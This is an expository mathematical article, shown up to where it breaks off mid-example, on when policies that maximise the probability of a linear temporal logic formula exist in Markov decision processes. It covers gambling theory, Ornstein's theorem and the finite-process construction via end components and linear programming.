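# When a policy that maximises the probability of a temporal-logic formula exists in a Markov decision process, and what to do when none does

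## What it means to maximise the probability of a temporal-logic formula

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a world where chance decides part of what happens. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing properties of endless runs, such as that something happens eventually, never, again and again, or not before something else. Given an MDP and an LTL formula, the control problem is to find a way of acting that maximises the probability that the formula is true.

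Temporal logic came into computer science with Amir Pnueli's work on program correctness, and verification researchers later applied it to programs that make random choices. Roboticists took up the same problem. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) look for the control strategy that maximises the probability of completing a task, such as visiting three regions in a fixed order forever while avoiding a fourth. A best strategy exists in many settings, but in others there is always a better strategy than any given one.

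### Processes, policies and probabilities

A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. Each state is labelled with the atomic propositions that are true in it, which are simple facts such as "the door is open". At each step, the agent picks an action available in the current state, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on that state and action. This continues forever, and the resulting infinite sequence of states is called a run.

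*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a small example of a system that must carry out a task. After a set-up step, the system can use a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads back to the start, or a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a failure state. A reset leads from the failure state back to the start. In a harsher variant there is no reset, and the safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and leads back to the start with probability 0.6.

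A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. Policies are also called strategies, schedulers or adversaries. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. A finite-memory policy also uses one of finitely many memory values, which it updates at each step by a fixed rule. A history-dependent policy may use the whole past. Each kind can be deterministic or randomised, which gives the six classes that Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) distinguish in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*. Ding and colleagues instead define a policy as an infinite sequence of functions from states to actions, one per time step, so the agent's choice can depend on the current state and the time but not on how it reached that state.

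Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines the run, so every finite beginning of a run has a probability. Suppose the system tries the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6 on its first attempt, then uses the safe one on all later attempts. This policy needs two memory values, one for "first attempt" and one for "later". The beginning "start, set-up, risky procedure, failure" then has probability 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The cylinder of that beginning, which is the set of all infinite runs that start with it, has the same probability. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, exactly one probability measure extends these cylinder probabilities to all sets that can be built from cylinders using complements and countable unions.

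### Five formulas

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with "and", "not" and two temporal operators. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give the usual definition in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. X φ holds at step i of a run if φ holds at step i + 1. φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j. F φ ("eventually") abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ ("always") abbreviates "not F not φ". A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

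| Formula | In plain words | The satisfying runs |
|---|---|---|
| F a | a holds at least once (reachability) | for some n, a holds at step n |
| G ¬d | d never holds (safety) | the complement of F d |
| GF p | p holds infinitely often (Büchi) | for every n, p holds at some step m ≥ n |
| FG q | from some step on, q always holds (co-Büchi) | for some n, q holds at every step m ≥ n |
| a U b | b holds at some step, and a at every step before it | for some n, b holds at step n and a at steps 0 to n − 1 |

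A run fails a U b if b never holds, even if a holds for ever. Operators can also be nested. In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room for ever. They write the task as GF(o ∧ XF c), which means that infinitely often the robot is in the office and will later be in the coffee room.

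The last column of the table matters because not every set of infinite runs has a probability. Whether a holds at step n depends only on the first n + 1 states, so that event is a union of cylinders and has a probability. "For some n" is a countable union of such events and "for every n" a countable intersection, so both are measurable too. The argument extends to any formula by induction on its structure. "Not" gives a complement, "and" an intersection, X a shift by one step, and U a countable union of finite intersections. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis credit the general result to a 1985 paper by Moshe Vardi. They also note that the family of measurable sets is the same under every scheduler, so a formula has a probability under every policy, though the value may differ.

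### The value and the policies that attain it

Write P_π(φ) for the satisfaction probability of φ under the policy π: the probability that a run produced by π satisfies φ. Let Π be the class of policies that the agent may use. The value is the supremum, or least upper bound,

V = sup { P_π(φ) : π in Π },

and the optimal set is

Π_max = { π in Π : P_π(φ) = V }.

A policy is ε-optimal if its satisfaction probability is at least V − ε. An ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0, since otherwise V − ε would be an upper bound smaller than V. The definition does not guarantee that an optimal policy, the case ε = 0, exists. These definitions are relative to a starting state. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses "uniformly" only for a policy that is optimal, or ε-optimal, from every state.

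In the harsher variant of the task example, the supremum of the probability of F success is also a maximum. Suppose the agent makes up to n safe attempts and then, if it is back at the start, takes the risky procedure. With n = 0 it succeeds with probability 0.5. Allowing one more safe attempt changes the success probability from x to 0.3 + 0.6x, which gives 0.6, 0.66, 0.696, 0.7176 and so on, approaching 0.75. An agent that always uses the safe procedure attains this supremum, since it succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

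Now suppose a process has infinitely many stages. At stage n, the agent either continues to stage n + 1 or stops and succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). If it never stops, it fails. Stopping at stages 1, 2 and 3 succeeds with probability 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 respectively. The least upper bound of the success probabilities over all stages is 1, but no stage gives a probability of exactly 1.

Randomising does not help. Let p_n be the probability that the agent stops at stage n. Its chance of success is the sum of p_n(1 − 2^(−n)) over all n, which equals the probability that it ever stops minus the sum of p_n 2^(−n). If the agent stops with positive probability, the subtracted sum is positive and the chance of success is below 1; if it never stops, the chance is 0. So no policy attains the value, which is 1, and the optimal set is empty. Success is called limit-sure because policies can succeed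 with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but it is not almost-sure because no single policy succeeds with probability 1. In a workshop talk, *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) present the same sequence of odds as the dilemma of Odysseus in the strait between Scylla and Charybdis.

In both examples, more patient policies satisfy the formula with higher probability. As the number of safe attempts grows, this probability approaches 0.75, and the limiting policy, which makes only safe attempts, achieves it. Stopping later and later brings the probability close to 1, but the limiting policy never stops and satisfies the formula with probability 0.

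A supremum that no policy attains can also be less than 1. *Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (2011) constructs a process with a few control states and one integer counter in which a sequence of policies makes the probability of termination approach 3/4, but the probability is less than 3/4 under every policy.

### Which policies the agent may use

The class Π appears in both definitions, and changing it can change the value, the optimal set or both. This can happen with only two states. Suppose a robot is in a room, and at each step it either waits or leaves for good. Let r mean "the robot is in the room" and take the formula X r ∧ F ¬r, which holds if the robot is still in the room after one step and is outside at some point.

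The only deterministic memoryless policies are "always wait", which never gets the robot out, and "always leave", which gets it out too early. Both satisfy the formula with probability 0, so within this class the value is 0 and both are optimal. A randomised memoryless policy leaves with probability p at each step. If p > 0, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1, so the formula holds exactly when the robot waits at the first step, which has probability 1 − p. This probability approaches 1 as p approaches 0, but at p = 0 the robot never leaves and the probability is 0. The value is therefore 1, and no policy in this class attains it. With one bit of memory, the robot can wait once and then leave, which satisfies the formula with probability 1.

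So "no optimal policy exists" is an incomplete statement unless it specifies the class of policies. Even "randomised" is ambiguous, because the agent could toss a coin at every step or toss one coin at the start to choose a deterministic policy to follow throughout. With unlimited memory the two are equivalent, by Kuhn's theorem from game theory. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) describes how the equivalence fails for finite-memory strategies. In the robot example, a single toss between "always wait" and "always leave" gives probability 0 whatever the coin's bias, while tossing at every step can give a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

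In the 2017 paper, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues construct an infinite process with a parity objective, in which states carry numbers and a run wins if the highest number that recurs infinitely often is even. Every finite-memory policy, randomised or not, wins there with probability 0, while a policy with infinite memory wins with probability 1. Allowing only finite-memory policies would therefore lower the value from 1 to 0 and make every policy optimal within that class. The choice of class also matters in practice. For processes whose state the agent cannot observe directly, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes the restriction to finite-state controllers as a possible way round an undecidable problem, but one with fundamental limitations.

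### An empty optimal set and an impossible task

Voloshin and colleagues call a policy probability-optimal if it satisfies the formula with the highest probability, and they write the set of such policies as an argmax over randomised "Markovian" policies. Here "Markovian" means memoryless on the product process, which combines the MDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the formula. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) explains that an optimal memoryless policy on the product becomes an optimal finite-memory policy on the original MDP. For example, the robot in the room lacked one bit of memory, whether the first step had passed, and an automaton for its formula records that bit.

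Voloshin and colleagues then look for the lowest-cost policy within the argmax. This is sensible if the set has many members, as it tends to in practice. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, remark that if one policy satisfies a formula almost surely, typically many do, possibly infinitely many. But an argmax can be empty, and then there is no lowest-cost policy to find. This cannot happen in the finite processes that both papers consider, but the notation alone does not show whether the argmax is empty.

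When a task cannot be done, every policy is optimal, so an empty optimal set does not mean that the task is impossible. Suppose the formula is a contradiction, such as F a ∧ G ¬a, or requires reaching a when a is out of reach in the process. Then every policy satisfies it with probability 0, so the value is 0 and every policy attains it. Forejt and colleagues use this fact when they extract a policy from a computation, allowing any action in states from which the target is out of reach. The value can also be 0 when some runs satisfy the formula. In the harsher task example, a run could go round the loop of safe attempts for ever without success or failure, but such runs have probability 0 under every policy. The formula "neither success nor failure, ever" therefore has value 0, and all policies are optimal for it.

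The set of maximising policies can be empty only if the value is positive. If the value is 0, every policy attains it, because no probability is below 0. Maximising then gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, and the thing to reconsider is the formula. If the set is empty, the agent can satisfy the formula with positive probability, as close to the value as it likes. But maximising gives it a reason to reject every policy, because another always does strictly better.

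An optimal policy always exists in a finite Markov decision process if the agent can observe the state and use finite memory. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) cites this as a known result. An optimal policy may not exist if there are infinitely many states, if states are hidden from the agent, or if its memory is more tightly limited.

Finite runs give limited information about the probability of a formula whose truth may depend on the whole infinite run, even when the process is finite. Voloshin and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited data from a simulator cannot verify an LTL formula unless it also knows a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities.

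If the set is empty, the instruction to maximise does not determine what an agent should do. In the stopping example, the agent has to stop at some stage. If it stops at stage 20, it fails less than once in a million runs, but waiting one more stage would halve that failure rate.

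## 1965–1979: gambling theory finds problems with no optimal policy

In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage published *How to Gamble If You Must*, a book about a gambler who chooses bets to try to reach a target fortune. Their gambling problems have a set of fortunes and, for each fortune, a set of gambles, which are probability distributions over the next fortune. Fortunes correspond to the states of an MDP and gambles to its actions. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, list "gambling houses" among the other names for such models. A gambler who maximises the probability of reaching a goal is maximising the probability of satisfying the formula F goal.

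The classic case is red-and-black, the running example in *Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999). A gambler with x dollars stakes any whole number of dollars up to x, wins the stake with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p. Bold play stakes everything, or just enough to hit the target if that is less. Timid play stakes one dollar at a time. Suppose the gambler has 1 dollar and wants 4. Bold play needs two wins in a row, so it succeeds with probability p². If p = 0.4, that is 0.16, compared with about 0.12 for timid play. If p = 0.6, it is 0.36, compared with about 0.42. A long series of small bets favours whichever side has the better odds. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal whenever p is at most 1/2, and Leo Breiman proved that timid play is optimal above 1/2.

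Dubins and Savage proved that if there are finitely many fortunes and finitely many gambles at each, some memoryless policy (called "stationary" in gambling theory) attains the highest probability of reaching the goal. If there are infinitely many gambles, there may be no optimal policy, even with only three fortunes. In an example of Hill's, the gambler picks any number p below 1, then reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise goes broke for good. The supremum of the probabilities of reaching the goal is 1, but no choice of p attains it.

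### The stopping example in full

The stopping example spreads the same choice over time, so the agent never has more than two actions, continuing or stopping. If it stops at stage n, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − 2^(−n) and otherwise fails. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar process as a ladder, which the agent can keep climbing or leave for a chance at the target.

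An agent still on the ladder at stage n must have continued n − 1 times, so it has only one possible history and memory adds nothing. Any policy therefore amounts to the probabilities p_1, p_2, … of stopping at each stage and the probability p_∞ of never stopping. Its success probability is an average of numbers below 1, weighted by these probabilities, so randomising cannot attain the value. The argument relies on the weights adding up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do, and does not apply to a lottery over the stages that is only finitely additive.

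Near-optimal policies are easy to find. Stopping at stage n leaves an error of 2^(−n), so for an error of at most ε, the agent can stop at the first n that is at least log₂(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 this is stage 7, where the error is about 0.0078, compared with about 0.0156 at stage 6.

Any policy that sometimes stops can be improved by delaying each stop by one stage. The delay halves the risk at every stopping point. If p_n is the probability that the original policy stops at stage n, the success probability rises by half of p_1/2 + p_2/4 + p_3/8 + …, which is positive. A policy that never stops is worse than any policy that sometimes does.

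The usual way to prove that a maximum exists is to take the limit of better and better candidates. That method fails here because the limit is the policy that never stops. Over any fixed number of steps, a policy that stops late enough behaves exactly like the one that never stops, and the two differ only after that.

### The Dubins–Savage test

Dubins and Savage also found a test for optimality that shows why each policy in the stopping example is not optimal. An optimal policy must be thrifty, meaning that it loses no value at any step, and equalizing, meaning that it eventually converts the value it holds into success.

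For reachability, the test follows from two inequalities. Let V(s) be the value from state s, with V = 1 at the goal, and let S_t be the state after t steps. Under any policy the expected value of V(S_t) can never rise as t grows, because V(s) already allows for the best that the agent can do from s. It also cannot fall below the probability that the run has reached the goal by step t, because V is 1 there. So the expectation converges to a limit Λ(π), and

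V(s) ≥ Λ(π) ≥ P_π(F goal).

The policy is thrifty if V(s) = Λ(π) and equalizing if Λ(π) = P_π(F goal). It is optimal exactly when it is both. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* states this theorem for more general rewards. The shortfall of any policy, V(s) − P_π(F goal), is the sum of two amounts. The first, V(s) − Λ(π), is the value the agent loses through its choices. The second, Λ(π) − P_π(F goal), is the value it keeps forever without reaching the goal.

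In the stopping example, every stage has value 1. Stopping at stage n succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n), a loss of 2^(−n), while continuing loses no value because the next stage also has value 1.

| Policy | Value given up | Value kept but never used | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at stage 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stop at stage 7 | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.9922 |
| Toss a fair coin: stop at stage 7 or never | 0.0039 | 0.5 | 0.4961 |
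| Always continue | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Always continue" is thrifty, since it moves from one state of value 1 to the next, but it is not equalizing. For a general policy, the value given up is p_1/2 + p_2/4 + p_3/8 + …, and the value never used is p_∞. The first quantity is zero only if the agent never stops, in which case p_∞ = 1. No policy is therefore both thrifty and equalizing, which again shows that no optimal policy exists.

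Dubins and Savage stated their test for finitely additive probabilities. In *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972), Sudderth restated it for countably additive ones and added necessary and sufficient conditions for ε-optimality, which their book does not cover.

### Waiting for ever in a finite process

The second part of the test matters even when an optimal policy exists. Suppose a process has three states: a room, a goal and a failure state. In the room the agent can "wait", which keeps it there, or "go", which leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to failure with probability 0.1. The value of the room is 0.9, and an agent that goes at once achieves it.

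Both actions preserve value. After "wait" the agent is still in a state worth 0.9, and after "go" the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An agent that computes the values correctly and then picks any action that preserves them may therefore pick "wait" every time. It then succeeds with probability 0, even though at every step it could still have picked "go" and succeeded with probability 0.9.

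Looking one step ahead cannot reveal the problem. The room's value x satisfies x = max(x, 0.9), where the first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of going. Every x from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation, so waiting could appear to justify a value that no policy achieves.

Delay alone does no harm here. An agent that waits a million steps and then goes is still optimal, and so is one that tosses a coin at each step and goes on the first head. Only the policy that never goes fails. As in the stopping example, policies that wait longer and longer converge to one that fails, but here each of them already attains the value, so the agent gains nothing by waiting longer. In the stopping example, stopping at stage n always falls short of the value by 2^(−n).

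In a finite process, the agent can avoid the trap by choosing, among the actions that preserve value, one that can bring it a step closer to the goal along a shortest path of such actions. This rule selects "go" in the room, but it selects no action on the ladder, because "continue" is the only action there that preserves value and no sequence of "continue" actions reaches the goal.

Safety objectives avoid this problem. Kiefer and colleagues (2017) cite the result that if each state has finitely many successors, an agent maximises the probability of never visiting a bad set by always moving to a successor of highest value. A thrifty policy keeps the expected value at V(s) for ever. A run that has entered the bad set has value 0 and any other run has value at most 1, so the probability of still being safe after t steps is at least V(s) for every t. The probability of staying safe for ever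 is therefore also at least V(s). In the stopping example, "always continue" satisfies G ¬failure with probability 1, so it is optimal for that objective.

### Ornstein's theorem

David Blackwell approached these questions from dynamic programming. In the positive case, the agent maximises the expected total of rewards that are never negative. Reachability is the special case in which the agent receives 1 when it first reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) describes Blackwell's 1967 paper on whether memoryless policies can be near-optimal when the starting state is drawn from a given distribution. Blackwell proved a weak form of this claim for bounded returns and gave an example in which the stronger form fails.

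In *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, Ornstein (1969) proved a result that covers reachability in any MDP with countably many states. For every ε > 0, there is a single deterministic memoryless policy that reaches the goal from every starting state s with probability at least (1 − ε)V(s), even if the agent has infinitely many actions in some states.

The error here is multiplicative, meaning that the policy achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the value. Since V(s) is at most 1, the probability is also at least V(s) − ε, which is the additive form. The additive form is weaker when some values are very small. For example, suppose a walk on 0, 1, 2, … moves up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, the goal is 0, and the agent can give up at any point. The value from position n is (2/3)^n. An agent that gives up on reaching position 12 or higher loses at most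 (2/3)^12, or about 0.008, from any start, so its policy is within an additive error of 0.01 everywhere, even though it never succeeds from position 12 upwards. A multiplicative error of 0.01 rules this policy out because the agent must achieve at least 99 per cent of the value from every position.

Requiring one policy to work well from every starting state also restricts the choice of policy. In the stopping example, "stop at stage 7 and continue everywhere else" is a good policy from stage 1 but worthless from stage 8, because it never stops. "Continue before stage 7 and stop from then on" is within 0.01 of the supremum from every stage, and it is memoryless because the stage is part of the state.

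Having a good policy for each starting state does not immediately give a single policy that is good from all of them. For example, two rooms, A and B, may be joined by a corridor and each have a door to the goal. An agent starting in A can reach the goal by crossing to B and using B's door, and an agent starting in B can reach it by crossing to A and using A's door. A combined policy that uses the first plan's move in A and the second plan's move in B makes the agent walk back and forth forever.

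Ornstein's proof avoids such loops by fixing choices permanently, one region at a time. Kiefer and colleagues call the method plastering and present it in rounds, after listing the states as s_1, s_2 and so on:

1. In round i, take a memoryless policy σ that is within ε_i² of the value from s_i and agrees with all the choices fixed so far. Such a policy exists because a near-optimal policy gets almost all its success within some finite number of steps, which reduces the problem to a finite process.
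2. Fix the choices of σ, but only in the states from which σ is within ε_i of the value.
3. Starting from s_i, the agent leaves this region with probability at most ε_i. Outside it σ falls short by more than ε_i, so leaving more often would cost σ more than the ε_i² it can afford.
4. Every other state loses at most ε_i of its value, since an agent that enters the fixed region can follow σ from there.

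With ε_i = (ε/2) × 2^(−i), the losses over all rounds add up to less than ε. This version of the proof gives the additive bound.

Both conditions of the theorem are necessary. Kiefer and colleagues note that it is false when there are uncountably many states. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, obtained a multiplicative guarantee in the positive case, but only for almost every starting state under a given distribution. For general non-negative rewards, the value must also be finite. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) describes Ornstein's example where it is not. A randomised policy has infinite expected reward, but for every deterministic memoryless policy there are starting states from which it earns almost nothing. Reachability always meets this condition because probabilities never exceed 1.

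Blackwell also proved a result about exact optimality for positive problems with countably many states. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974), which extends the result to more general state spaces, states it as "if there is an optimal policy, then there is a stationary optimal policy". So for reachability, if no stationary policy is optimal, no policy with memory is optimal either.

### Hill's question

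Visiting a goal infinitely often, the Büchi objective GF goal, is harder. If the gambler who picks a success probability p below 1 faces the same choice again after each success, a memoryless policy uses the same p every time at the goal, so its probability of succeeding k times in a row shrinks to 0 as k grows. A policy that instead chooses p = 1 − ε/2^k at the k-th attempt fails at some point with probability at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε. Its choices depend only on the current state and the number of steps taken, so it is what gambling theorists call a Markov policy.

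Caution alone may not be enough, as another example in Hill's survey shows. At fortune 1 the gambler chooses a number n. With probability 2^(−n) the next fortune is the goal, from which the gambler returns to 1. With probability 3^(−n) the gambler goes broke for good, and otherwise stays at 1. The outcome depends on how long the gambler uses each n:

- Using the same n for ever leads to ruin with probability 1.
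- Using each n once gives a finite expected number of visits, at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so the visits stop.
- Using each n for about 2^n steps gives a substantial chance of a visit in every block, and hence infinitely many visits unless ruin comes first. The risk of ruin in block n is at most 2^n × 3^(−n) = (2/3)^n. If the gambler starts with block 15, the total risk is below 0.01.

These good policies choose larger and larger n, so they approach the gamble of staying at 1, which never reaches the goal.

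In *On the existence of good Markov strategies* (1979), Theodore Hill proved that with finitely many states some Markov policy always comes within ε of the value for this objective. Kiefer and colleagues report that he also proved this for countable processes in which the agent has a choice in only finitely many states. Hill and Victor Pestien later showed that near-optimal Markov policies exist in every countable process for the co-Büchi objective of eventually staying in the goal set for ever.

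In 1979, Hill left open the corresponding question about infinitely many visits: does every process with countably many states have, for every ε > 0, an ε-optimal policy that uses only the current state and the number of steps taken? Hill listed the question again in the 1999 survey, and it remained open for forty years in all before Kiefer and colleagues showed that the answer is no.

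## 1985–2004: in finite processes an optimal policy always exists

Between 1985 and 2004, computer scientists working on program verification settled the question for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can observe the state, every LTL formula has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses finite memory. This policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history and randomise their actions.

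The work began with concurrent programs, in which several components run side by side and a scheduler decides which one moves next. Such a program is correct if its specification φ holds with probability 1 under every scheduler. A verifier therefore looks for the worst scheduler for φ, which is the one that maximises the probability of ¬φ. This is mathematically the same problem as finding the best scheduler for a controller.

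In *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, Vardi (1985) solved the verification problem in time triply exponential in the length of the formula. He also proposed a shortcut that would have removed one exponential but, according to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, later found an error in it. In *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1990) studied MDPs whose objectives are sets of runs recognisable by finite automata, and in 1995 they solved Vardi's problem in doubly exponential time. Luca de Alfaro introduced the term "end component" for the central object of the proof in his 1997 doctoral thesis. In 2004 Krishnendu Chatterjee, Marcin Jurdziński and Thomas Henzinger proved that in finite games with parity objectives, where the agent faces an opponent as well as chance, both players have optimal policies that are deterministic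 and memoryless. This result covers MDPs, which are the special case without an opponent.

The proof reduces maximising the probability of the formula to maximising the probability that the agent reaches a certain set of states, a problem Dubins and Savage had solved for finite gambling houses.

### From the formula to a product process

Whether a run satisfies GF p depends on the whole run, but the agent has to act at each step. An automaton gives the agent a finite summary of the past. Ding and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has finitely many states, reads the labels of the run one at a time, and has exactly one next state for each state and label. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (L_i, K_i) of sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits L_i only finitely often and K_i infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic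 Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

For FG q, a two-state automaton is enough. It is in state "yes" after a label that contains q and in state "no" after any other label. Its only pair is L = {no} and K = {yes}, so it accepts a run exactly when q fails finitely often.

The automaton's determinism matters because the process is random. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves on the same label, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves meets its acceptance condition. Suppose the process is about to toss a fair coin, the formula is X heads ∨ X tails, and the automaton has one branch for each half of the formula. The formula holds with probability 1, but an agent that had to pick the branch before the toss would be right only half the time, so the calculation would give 1/2.

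The product process runs the MDP and the automaton together. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) define its states as pairs (s, q) of a process state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the automaton's next state, and probability 0 otherwise. The automaton adds no choices or randomness, and the history determines its state. Every policy on the product therefore corresponds to a policy on the original process with the same satisfaction probability, and vice versa.

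The construction assumes that the agent sees the labels. Ding and colleagues consider a robot that learns only on entering a room whether, for example, an item is waiting there. They assume that the probability of each such fact is known and that separate observations are independent. They add the observed facts to the state, which gives a larger MDP that is still finite and fully observed.

### Where a run ends up

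An end component is a set D of product states together with a non-empty set of allowed actions for each of them. It has to meet two conditions:

- No allowed action has any chance of leading out of D.
- The agent can travel from any state of D to any other by allowed actions.

Under any policy, with probability 1, the state–action pairs that a run uses infinitely often form an end component. Suppose a run uses action a in state x infinitely often, and a leads from x to y with probability ρ > 0. Each use misses y with probability 1 − ρ, whatever happened before, so the probability that k uses in a row all miss y is at most (1 − ρ)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows. So with probability 1 the run also visits y infinitely often, and since y has finitely many actions, the run uses at least one of them infinitely often. This proves the first condition. For the second, the run eventually uses only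 the pairs that it uses infinitely often. It keeps returning to each of their states, so it travels from any of them to any other using only those pairs.

This argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, so the result covers policies with unlimited memory. But the process must be finite. In the stopping example, an agent that always continues visits each stage only once, so it uses no state–action pair infinitely often.

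Whether the automaton accepts depends only on which states recur for ever. An end component is accepting if, for some i, it contains a state whose automaton part lies in K_i and none whose automaton part lies in L_i. With probability 1, then, a run satisfies the formula exactly when the pairs it uses infinitely often form an accepting end component. Let W be the set of all states that belong to at least one accepting end component. A satisfying run has to enter W, so for every policy π

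P_π(φ) ≤ P_π(F W).

### Winning inside an accepting end component

For the opposite inequality, the agent needs a way to win once it is in W, and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis describe one that needs no randomisation. In an accepting end component D, they choose a state x whose automaton part lies in K_i and build a tree with a path from every other state of D to x. In each of those other states, the agent takes an allowed action that has a positive probability of moving to the next state on the path. In x, it takes any allowed action.

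If D has n states and the smallest positive transition probability is ρ, the agent reaches x within n steps with probability at least ρ^n. The probability of missing x for kn steps is at most (1 − ρ^n)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows, so the agent reaches x with probability 1. The same holds after every visit, so the agent returns to x infinitely often with probability 1. It also never leaves D, so it avoids L_i and satisfies the formula with probability 1.

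Accepting end components can overlap, and a state in two of them would have two instructions. To avoid this, we number the components and have the agent always follow the lowest-numbered one that contains its current state. The number can only fall during a run, so it eventually stops changing, and from then on the agent follows one tree. This gives a single deterministic memoryless policy that wins with probability 1 from every state of W.

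An agent can therefore follow any policy π until it enters W and then switch to the trees, which satisfies the formula with probability at least P_π(F W). Together with the first inequality, this shows that the value of the formula is the highest probability of reaching W. Voloshin and colleagues divide their learning algorithm the same way, with one policy for reaching W and another for staying in it.

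A graph search finds W. For each pair, it deletes the states whose automaton part is in L_i, finds the maximal end components of what is left, and keeps those that contain a state from K_i. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use a similar search to test whether an accepting end component exists. They split the graph into its strongly connected components, then remove the edges between components and any component with no accepting state. Next they remove each state that has lost a random transition, and repeat. Each pass takes linear time, and there are at most as many passes as states.

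### The highest probability of reaching W

Let V(u) be the supremum of the probabilities of reaching W from the product state u. These values solve a linear program with one variable x_u for each state:

minimise the sum of all x_u, subject to

- x_u = 1 for every u in W;
- x_u ≥ 0 for every u;
- x_u ≥ Σ_v P(u, a, v) x_v for every u outside W and every action a available in u.

The values V satisfy the constraints, because an agent in u can always take a and then continue with a near-optimal policy. No solution x is smaller than V at any state. If the run stops on entering W, the expected value of x at the current state never rises and is always at least the probability that the run has already entered W, as with V in the Dubins–Savage test. So x_u ≥ P_π(F W) for every policy π, and hence x_u ≥ V(u).

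This is why the program minimises. In the wait-or-go process of the previous section, every number from 0.9 upwards satisfies the constraints for the room, but the value is the smallest of them, 0.9.

An action is tight if its constraint holds with equality at the solution V. An agent that uses only tight actions loses no value at any step, but it may still never reach W. It can reach W only if some path of tight actions leads there. In a finite process, every state of positive value has such a path.

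Suppose some states of positive value had none, and let U be the set of these states. Tight actions in U then lead only to states in U or to states of value 0. Multiply x_u by 1 − ε for every u in U. The tight constraints in U still hold because both sides shrink by the same factor. The other constraints in U were slack, so they also hold if ε is small enough. Constraints outside U still hold because their right-hand sides can only fall. This gives a solution smaller than V, which is impossible because V is the smallest.

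That argument needs a single ε that is small enough for every constraint, which always exists when there are finitely many constraints. In the stopping example, the constraint for stopping at stage n has slack 2^(−n). This tends to 0 as n grows, so no single ε works for all stages.

In a finite process the agent can therefore use the rule that avoided the wait-or-go trap, which is to follow a shortest path of tight actions to W from any state of positive value. If there are N product states and the smallest positive transition probability is ρ, the agent reaches W from any such state within N steps with probability at least ρ^N. So with probability 1 the run eventually enters either W, where the value is 1, or a state of value 0. Since tight actions keep the expected value at V(u), the probability of entering W is V(u).

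Combining this rule outside W with the trees inside W gives a deterministic memoryless policy on the product that attains the value. To follow this policy in the original process, the agent keeps the current automaton state in memory and updates it with each new label.

### An example with a detour

For example, the formula GF p ∧ G ¬d requires that p hold infinitely often and that d never hold. In s0 the agent has two actions. "Direct" leads to a good region with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a permanent failure state, where d holds. "Detour" leads to s1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise back to s0. The only action in s1 leads to the good region with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the failure state. The good region has two rooms, g1 and g2, and p holds only in g2. In g1 the agent can rest or cross to g2, and from g2 it returns to g1.

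The automaton has three states. It is in "dead" once d has occurred; before that, it is in "hit" if the latest label contains p and in "miss" if it doesn't. Its only pair is L = {dead} and K = {hit}. The product has five reachable states, because each state of the process occurs with only one state of the automaton.

A run can stay for ever in the failure state, in g1 by taking the action "rest", or in the two rooms together. The first two are rejecting end components and the third is accepting, so W = {g1, g2}. An agent that rests in g1 for ever has reached W but still fails the formula, so it needs the tree's instruction to cross.

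The linear program has three constraints outside W and the failure state:

| State and action | Constraint | At the solution |
|---|---|---|
| s1, only action | x₁ ≥ 0.9 | tight |
| s0, direct | x₀ ≥ 0.8 | 0.1 to spare |
| s0, detour | x₀ ≥ 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₀ | tight |

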